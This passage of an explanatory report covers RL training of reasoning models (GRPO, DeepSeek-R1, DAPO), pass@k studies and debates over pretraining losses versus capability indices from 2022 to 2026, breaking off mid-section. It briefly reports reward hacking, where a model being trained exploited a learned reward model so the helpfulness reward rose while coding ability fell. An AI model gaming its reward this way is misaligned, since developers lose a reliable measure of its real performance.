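If a model solves a problem with probability p, all K independent attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^K. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that about 18.5% of groups of 16 fail completely at p = 0.1 and 2.8% at p = 0.2. At p = 0.01, the figure is 85%. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that, with groups of eight, p must lie between about 0.18 and 0.82 for at least four-fifths of groups to contain both successes and failures. The model therefore learns fastest from problems of moderate difficulty.

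A toy experiment in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) shows that GRPO depends on the model finding the right answer by chance. The model had to press coloured buttons in the right order. When the code was green, blue, red, the untrained model got it right 60% of the time, and GRPO raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red, red, green, none of 256 attempts succeeded, and the success rate stayed at zero. A person would have crossed off the combinations that failed, but GRPO keeps no record of them.

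*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, in larger runs, checkpoints that completely failed a higher share of problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. That fits the explanation, but a weaker model will also fail more problems for other reasons, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much the missing signal matters.

The most widely used remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all the same and keep sampling until the batch is full of groups with differing rewards. Adding this step, called dynamic sampling, raised the DAPO team's model from 42% to 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards the hardest problems and narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, and proposes making more attempts at hard problems instead.

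Another approach is to make a hard problem temporarily easier. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the model a hint when its own attempts fail. If the chance of success is 1% without the hint and 20% with it, sixteen attempts without the hint have a 15% chance of producing at least one solution, while eight without it and eight with it have an 85% chance. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) starts the model partway through a known solution and adjusts the starting point to the model's success rate. These methods can produce solutions to problems that plain GRPO never solves, but a person or another model has to supply the hint or partial solution.

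### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The public first saw what this kind of training could do when OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. In DeepSeek's comparison, which takes o1's results from OpenAI's reports, a later version of o1 scored 79.2% on AIME 2024, while GPT-4o scored 9.3%. OpenAI published neither the tasks nor the training algorithm, so outsiders could not tell what had produced o1's results.

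DeepSeek disclosed much more, first in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and then in *Nature*. The *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples would limit the approaches the model tried. They instructed the model only to write out its reasoning and then its answer. They used fixed rules to calculate the whole reward, half for a correct answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

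R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. Training ran for 10,400 updates of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it reached 86.7% when the team took its most common answer to each question. DeepSeek estimates that the training used about 101,000 GPU hours, which would cost $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the cost of the base model.

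The model may have seen the AIME 2024 problems before, because the exam took place before July 2024, when the base model's training text ends. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad is a better check because it came after the cutoff. Memorised answers therefore can't explain why R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it while DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model with the same base, scored 43.2%.

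R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward included no bonus for length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned on its own that thinking longer and checking its work helps. That is probably mostly right, since longer attempts were correct more often and so received more reward. But two details of the set-up may have exaggerated the growth. First, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The word "wait", whose sudden rise the team calls an "aha moment", also became frequent only after about update 8,000. Second, *DAPO* reports that the original form of GRPO penalises rambling too weakly because it averages over the tokens within each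 attempt. In the DAPO team's own runs, this let answers fill up with repetition.

The DAPO team also tested whether the result could be reproduced. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba that scored near zero on AIME 2024, and trained it on 17,000 mathematics problems. Plain GRPO reached only 30%, compared with the 47% that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. After several changes, including dynamic sampling and the higher clipping limit, the team reached 50% with half as many updates as DeepSeek. The method therefore works outside DeepSeek, but the details left out of the published recipes had a large effect on the results.

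A base model that scores near zero on the exam can still improve if it occasionally solves some of the 17,000 training problems, because the correct attempts it needs in order to learn come from those problems and not from the exam. Getting better at the problems it can sometimes solve brings harder ones within reach. R1-Zero's results on MATH, a benchmark with five levels of difficulty, show this pattern. Its accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95% and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the course of training. Researchers disagree about how far this process can go beyond what the base model could already do.

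### What R1 added

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and switched between English and Chinese, and it followed instructions badly. DeepSeek therefore built R1 by alternating fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and models rewrite them in a more natural style, and fine-tuned the base model on them. Next, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, adding a small reward for keeping to one language. It then sampled many solutions from the resulting model, kept about 600,000 reasoning examples, and added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks. Starting again from the base model, it fine-tuned on all of these examples. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable tasks with general requests. For the general requests, other models trained on preference and safety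 data supplied the reward.

The preprint gives the scores at each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval compares its general answers with another model's.

| Version | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 1,444 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model fine-tuned on a few thousand solutions | 59.0 | 1,534 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
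| Dev2 | Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1,687 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1,746 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8 | 2,029 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scored four points lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its big gains were in competitive programming, following instructions and writing.

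Dev3 is the most interesting row because the model matched R1-Zero on AIME without going through reinforcement learning itself. It only imitated examples, most of them solutions that an earlier model had written. Even a few thousand examples raised the base model's score from 15.6% to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning was needed to find the solutions, but ordinary training on text could then pass on most of the benefit. DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama.

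### Longer tasks, tools and software

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it had little practice in software engineering. DeepSeek had 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from GitHub, each with a description of the fault, the faulty code and tests that the code failed. But running the tests took so long that the company used little reinforcement learning on such work. As a result, R1 improved on DeepSeek-V3 mainly in the areas where it had practised. Its score on AIME doubled from 39.2% to 79.8%, while its score on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults, rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%.

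Developers have since extended the method to agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* defines an agent as a model plus a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests, returns the results and calls the model again until the task is finished. In a software environment, the model might search the files, edit one, run the program, read the error message and try again. The whole sequence of actions and results counts as one attempt. At the end, the checker runs the tests and gives a reward of 1 or 0 as before. Updates apply only to the tokens the model wrote, since it didn't produce the error messages.

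Long tasks make the shortage of signal worse. If a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it succeeds in 12% of attempts. With 50 steps this drops to 0.5%, and about 92% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. Each attempt also takes longer to run, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which steps went wrong. A partial solution is to compare parts of attempts. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites two variants of GRPO made for agents. One of them, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, finds points where several attempts reached the same situation and compares what the model did next in each. This scores individual steps, but only when situations recur.

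### What the method takes from people

Reinforcement learning of this kind needs very little human writing. The preprint lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems besides the bug fixes, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Each comes with an answer or a set of tests, and none needs a worked solution. The mathematics problems average 122 tokens, so they total about 3.2 million tokens, less than a four-millionth of the text used in pretraining. The model writes the rest of the training text itself, which would come to about 27 billion tokens if R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens each.

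Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than large-scale human annotation. This is a fair description of the reinforcement learning stage, but that stage starts from a base model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. According to the preprint, this text contained much mathematics and code, and with it many examples of step-by-step human reasoning, which is why the model could produce plausible attempts before reinforcement learning began. Some of the web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have picked up part of its reasoning style from them.

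People also supply the means of checking answers. Competition organisers wrote the problems and their answers. DeepSeek had a model propose tests for programming problems, but to find out which tests were good, it needed correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted to contests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no dependable way to check them.

No rule can distinguish good answers from bad ones in writing and conversation, so DeepSeek used learned reward models instead. These have flaws that the model being trained can learn to exploit. In one run, the reward for helpfulness kept rising while the model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final training stage.

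## Whether pretraining or reinforcement learning raised capabilities between 2022 and 2026

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 share a base model, so comparing them gives a fairly clean measure of what later training can add. V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and R1, released less than a month later, scores 140. Such clean comparisons are rare because a new model usually has a new base, more reinforcement learning and a longer chain of thought all at once, and until November 2026 the leading American companies seldom disclosed how good their base models were.

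### The speed-up of 2024

Without those figures, researchers could only look at when progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also found that the length of tasks models can complete began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

The April 2024 date for the change is probably imprecise, because it is estimated from a handful of leading models whose scores each have an error of several points. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4's score, for example, runs from 121 to 130. If the date were exact, it would be hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning models caused the change, because OpenAI did not release the preview of o1 until September.

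In April 2026 Epoch AI returned to the question with a stricter method. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the task lengths, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve will always match past data well, so Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the early models only, measured its error on the models of the following six months, added the next model to the early group, and repeated this until the data ran out. It then dropped observations to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

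For three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. Using the latest ECI data, Epoch AI estimates that scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. Several curves that bend steadily upwards forecast almost as well, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate.

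WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. That would fit the view that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up elsewhere. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

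The study shows when the speed-up happened more clearly than why, because, as Epoch points out, heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The gap between 14 and 6 points also overstates what these changes added, because companies moved their best people and most of their effort to reasoning models and would otherwise have put that effort into something else.

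### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5, as part of his case for using loss to track and limit progress. OpenAI had measured them on a fixed sample of its own code. It had long used this kind of test. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Private code makes a good test because it is not on the web, so models are less likely to have seen it during training. In a discussion excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, OpenAI staff call the company's code their best held-out text and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

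GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki dates the first groundbreaking results in mathematics to a model with a loss of about 0.76. These losses are equivalent to about 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token, so code compressed with the third model would take up 23% less space than the same code compressed with GPT-3.5.

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve and capability scores for both companies' models. Anthropic computes these scores with its adaptation of Epoch AI's index, which adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, but they can be a rough check on each other. The table shows Kaplan's scores next to the public ones.

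| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch's public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | close to the next two | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | close to 3.5 and 3.7 | 133 | 134.3 |
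| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | close to the previous two | 140 | 141.8 |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for a revised version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

Anthropic's score rises by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changes. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o less than 3 points above GPT-4, which came out 14 months earlier. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. So in this period, OpenAI's work after pretraining raised the score about twice as much as a substantially better base model did. Both gains are too large to be noise, since Epoch's 90% intervals for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap.

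Neither comparison is as clean as R1 against V3. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o, so it probably also benefited from better fine-tuning, and some of its 10 points may be unrelated to loss. The 22 points include whatever o3 gained by thinking longer before it answered. Some gains at a given loss don't need long thinking, since Claude 3.6 scored 3 points more than Claude 3.5 without being a reasoning model. The larger gain, to Claude 3.7, came with the ability to reason at length, and Epoch AI tested that model with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking.

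A flat loss on code also doesn't rule out gains from pretraining. OpenAI could have trained a base model on better mathematics or science text without making it any better at predicting the company's own code. The resulting improvement would then be wrongly attributed to later training.

### Dividing the credit

OpenAI's figures nevertheless show fairly clearly what drove the gains in each period. Pretraining improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, when the loss fell by about 0.08, and then almost stopped improving. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss, yet it scores 27 points higher on Epoch's index. Most of OpenAI's gain between spring 2023 and the end of 2025 therefore came from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, which worked because pretraining had already produced a good enough base model.

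A percentage for the whole period from 2022 to 2026 is harder to give, because the value of each input depends on the other. The figures in the table fill three of the four cells needed to measure this effect:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.90 | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Loss of about 0.88 | GPT-4.5: 137 | ? |

The missing model has GPT-4.5's base and o3's training. If it scored 159, the two gains of 10 and 22 points would simply add up, and everyone could agree on the split. If it scored 170, there would be 11 points that neither change produces alone, and the split would depend on which change we count first:

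| Score of the missing model | Total gain | Credit to pretraining if counted first | Credit to pretraining if counted second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | 25 | 10 points (40%) | 3 points (12%) |
| 159 | 32 | 10 points (31%) | 10 points (31%) |
| 170 | 43 | 10 points (23%) | 21 points (49%) |

Averaging the results from the two orders gives a single number, but the equal weighting is a convention and adds no information about what happened.

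GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, comes closest to filling the gap. According to Mowshowitz, its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's, and it went through reasoning training. On Epoch's public scale, adding the two separate gains to GPT-4o's score would give about 156, and GPT-5.5 scores 159. This suggests that the gains from the two inputs roughly add up on this index. The comparison may even overstate how well the inputs complement each other, because GPT-5.5 benefited from a further year of progress in reinforcement learning after o3. The result also depends on the index's units, which come from a statistical model of benchmark scores. Stretching the upper end of the scale could make the combined gain larger than the sum of the separate gains.

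For open-weight models, Ivanov estimates that the scores of reasoning models with a given base-model loss rise 52% as fast as the best scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the best score rose by 10 points, models whose base was no better than before would rise by about 5. He wanted to know how much a cap on loss would slow AI progress, and he concludes that it would at most halve the speed, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he thinks is far from certain. Developers in his sample could choose how to divide their effort, and under a cap they would put more of it into reinforcement learning, so his figure does not mean that pretraining caused the other 48%.

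### The turn in 2026

OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in early 2026. Cotra and Denain, writing with Tom Cunningham for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the published losses. The first line falls by 0.022 a year, and the second, which starts in February 2026, falls by 0.156 a year. The second is 7.1 times as steep, and they give a range of 4 to 10 times. They left out OpenAI's newest unreleased model.

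The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the earlier rate, but takes just under one at the later rate. The earlier rate is an average over two very different periods. GPT-4 alone cut the loss by about 0.08 within a year or less of GPT-3.5, and then the loss hardly changed for almost three years. The fall in 2026 is therefore extraordinary compared with the years just before it, but less so compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. We would expect steps like these from a company that trains a new base model only occasionally.

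How big an improvement the new losses represent depends on a number that nobody outside OpenAI knows, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have on this code. The formula in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* makes room for it:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, c is the floor, and b is negative, so the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. If b is about −0.18, as the corrected scaling law of 2022 implies, cutting the loss from 0.90 to 0.76 takes 2.6 times the compute with a floor of zero, 11 times with a floor of 0.5, and 34 times with a floor of 0.6. Both larger runs and gains in compute efficiency count towards these multiples. The exponent comes from different text, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show that the same curve could reflect a modest improvement or a huge one. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute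 instead of release date, which would at least show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

### AI-assisted research or a backlog of ideas

AI systems may have begun to speed up the research that improves them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

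In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist explains the same trend differently. He argues that the 2024 speed-up in Epoch's index came from OpenAI, which then led the field for a while. Progress in Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when it also accelerated by a factor of about two. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were too weak. He therefore suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

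Epoch's public scores fit his description. The best Claude score rose at about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and at about 22 points a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025, so his explanation works only if Anthropic waited several months before using reinforcement learning on a large scale. The public record neither confirms this nor rules it out.

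Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger class of Anthropic models, scored well above the company's earlier trend in spring 2026. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the data quite well. If that is right, AI help would explain less of the change. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic calls the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company says it interviewed the researchers involved, but concedes that it can't support the attribution publicly. Its statement covers only the weaker assistants available at the time, so METR could still be right about the months that followed.

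The timing suggests that AI assistance did not cause the initial turn in OpenAI's loss. A base model that appeared in February or March 2026 took several months to train, so OpenAI must have settled its main design in 2025. AI assistance more plausibly contributed to the later part of the fall.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that METR's analysis should have started from a simpler story. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining, it could apply all the ideas that had piled up and also use the computers it had bought in the meantime. By gw's estimate, five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves enough time for a large run of three to four months,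 or for several overlapping ones.

This is the more convincing explanation of how the fall began. It needs no new cause, it fits the long flat stretch before 2026, and a company that had held back for two years could reach the multiples of compute worked out above. If it is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again as the backlog runs out. If AI systems are now driving the research, the loss should keep falling at least as fast, and the same should happen at other companies that had no backlog.

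### Whether the measurement is sound

The turn could also come partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. This tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so it tends to cut the same code into fewer and longer pieces, each of which is harder to predict. If it used 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. Pretraining might therefore have improved somewhat between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without the published losses showing it.

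That switch happened in 2024, so it cannot explain a fall in 2026. A second, undisclosed switch could explain it only if the newer tokenizer cut code into shorter pieces. The newer tokenizer would have to produce about 18% more tokens for the same text to make an unchanged model appear to go from 0.90 to 0.76. A company would be unlikely to choose such a tokenizer, because it would make the model slower and more expensive to run.

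Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same text, and unusually easy code would be easy for all of them. The bigger problem is that a few files may not represent code in general, let alone other kinds of writing.

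The remaining concern is that the sample is OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI has increased the share of code in its training text, the loss on code will fall faster than the model improves overall. The same could happen if newer training sets contain more code that resembles the company's own, for instance because models wrote both. Ivanov's results for open-weight models are somewhat reassuring, because they were much the same whether he measured loss on code, on web pages or on a mixture of other text. But he studied other companies' models and did not test whether their losses fell at the same speed on each kind of text. OpenAI could largely resolve the question by publishing losses on novels, news and scientific papers, measured per character so that changes in the tokenizer don't affect the comparison.

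### Why capability scores did not turn as well

The capability indices show no comparable change in 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, and its data include models released well after February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156 that month. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about seven months later. That is a gain of about 17 points a year, slightly above the long-run trend of 14. If gains on the index had sped up sevenfold, as the improvement in loss did, GPT-6 Astra would have scored more than 210.

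An equal drop in loss need not bring an equal gain in score, so the index need not follow the loss closely. Still, the absence of any clear change in the index's trend is puzzling. In 2024 and 2025 the index rose steadily while OpenAI's loss hardly moved, so reinforcement learning and longer thinking must have supplied most of the gain. In 2026 the base model also improved rapidly, so the index should have risen noticeably faster if reinforcement learning and longer thinking had kept contributing as before. At the rate suggested by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, where a 0.028 drop in loss came with a 10-point gain, a drop to 0.76 alone would add about 50 points.

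Perhaps reinforcement learning began to yield less just as pretraining began to yield more, and the two changes cancelled out. We would expect something like this if Ord is right that the first large increases in reinforcement learning were a one-off, although it would be a coincidence for the trend line to stay so straight.

The index may also be getting less precise for the best models. As they approach full marks on most benchmarks, only a few hard benchmarks can still distinguish between them. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost 6 points wide, compared with about 3 for o3. Intervals of that size could obscure a moderate speed-up over a few months, but not a sevenfold one.

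The index scores are weak evidence against the idea that the lower loss mainly reflected more practice with code. If it did, the gains should be concentrated in programming. But Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index and scored only 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The evidence is weak because predicting code and carrying out a software project are different skills.

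METR's own capability index, the MCI, shows no turn either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it alongside METR's other tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On December 5, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and a colleague suggested in a short note that differences in how well models use additional output tokens could explain the mismatch between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report by Techkoll, stresses that this is a hypothesis and that METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research reports.

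Such a difference could hide a better base model. Suppose an older model scores 130 with answers of 1,000 tokens and gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in length, while a newer one with a lower loss starts at 140 but gains only 6 points each time. The newer model's lead shrinks from 10 points at 1,000 tokens to 2 points at 100,000, because the older model gains more from thinking for longer. Benchmarks usually let models write at length, so they would show only the small lead, whereas the loss, which involves no chain of thought, would reflect the whole improvement.

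Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same benchmarks with the chain of thought switched off or tightly limited in length. If the hypothesis is right, these scores should turn upwards in early 2026, at the same time as the change in OpenAI's loss. Pachocki said that the company's models have become much smarter even without written reasoning, which suggests that the scores might do so, but he gave no scores.

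## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out those already there

OpenAI's o3 scores far higher than GPT-4o even though their pretraining loss is almost the same, so the company's work after pretraining made a large difference. The scores do not show whether reinforcement learning taught the model to solve problems that used to be beyond it or made it reliably solve problems it could already solve occasionally. If reinforcement learning can only bring out abilities that pretraining put there, a shortage of text would eventually limit gains from both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

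### The pass@k test

Researchers usually test this by giving the base model many attempts. If training has only made the model more reliable, the base model should solve the same problems given enough tries. When a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one correct answer in k independent attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The pass@k of a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

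In a hypothetical benchmark with two problems, the base model solves each problem 2% of the time. The trained model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead at first, but the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts. A comparison of single attempts would show a large improvement but not that the trained model can no longer solve one of the problems.

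The average can also hide changes in which problems a model can solve. If the example included a third problem, which the base model never solves and the trained model solves 90% of the time, both models would score about two-thirds at 256 attempts, although each could solve a problem that the other could not.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, each with a version trained with RLVR. They also tested two programming models and one that reads images. Most models got 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

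The researchers found that in nearly every comparison, the trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

To see how the gap develops, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

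| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They also found that the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a sample of programming problems, the model could solve one problem after training that it couldn't solve before, but it could no longer solve four others.

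Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, does not teach new ways of reasoning. They contrasted it with distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger model's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k they tried, presumably because the solutions contained methods the base model didn't have.

The evidence for a loss of coverage is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The team compared six training algorithms, and one of them, Reinforce++, slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. Most of the others scored within a point or two of the base model. The clear drop in the table came late in a long run on few problems. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes through the training set. Between steps 150 and 450, the score on the training problems rose by 16 points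 and the score on the test problems by only 3, so the model was mostly learning those particular problems. Training on the same problems this many times could reduce coverage even if reinforcement learning on fresh problems would not.

The evidence that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning is stronger than the evidence that they pull ahead. Catching up is enough to weaken the view that these training runs created new abilities.

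### Lucky guesses

A base model can get credit under pass@k for a right answer it reached by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely as k grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess evenly across that range, but a model whose answers vary widely will get more lucky hits than one that keeps giving the same answer.

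In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its chain of thought was also sound. There were too many solutions to check by hand, so they had a smaller reasoning model judge each one several times. They compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with the version the DAPO team had trained.

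Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is better evidence because that exam took place after the base model's training text ends. The trained model's lead was small on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found sound solutions, and it had no lead on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training only on mathematics with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for physics and free-form answers.

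Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains of thought are sound, and that sound chains lead to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. The mean reward is then 0.26 and the standard deviation 0.44. Under GRPO's scoring rule, sound chains score +1.46 on average and unsound ones −0.36, so training makes sound chains more common. This explanation holds only if sound chains succeed more often than unsound ones, which Wen and colleagues admit is not always true, and if some attempts succeed.

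Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. On the hardest grade-school problems that each model could solve, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the base model and 4 out of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model was getting its answers by luck. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a set of tests, and the crossing appeared on programming problems too.

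A base model's score also depends on how researchers prompt it. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined a model that already had a thinking mode before reinforcement learning. With the mode switched off, training brought large gains in sound solutions at high k. With the mode switched on both before and after training, those gains mostly vanished, so training had largely restored a way of answering that the prompt had suppressed. The trained model was still more reliable, scoring 7.2 points higher at one attempt with answers 25% shorter. This shows that prompting the starting model badly can make reinforcement learning appear to add more ability than it does. It does not refute Wen and colleagues, whose base model had no thinking mode, and the training run in *Steepest Paths First* lasted only 100 steps.

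Newer measurements are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and tested it in several fields:

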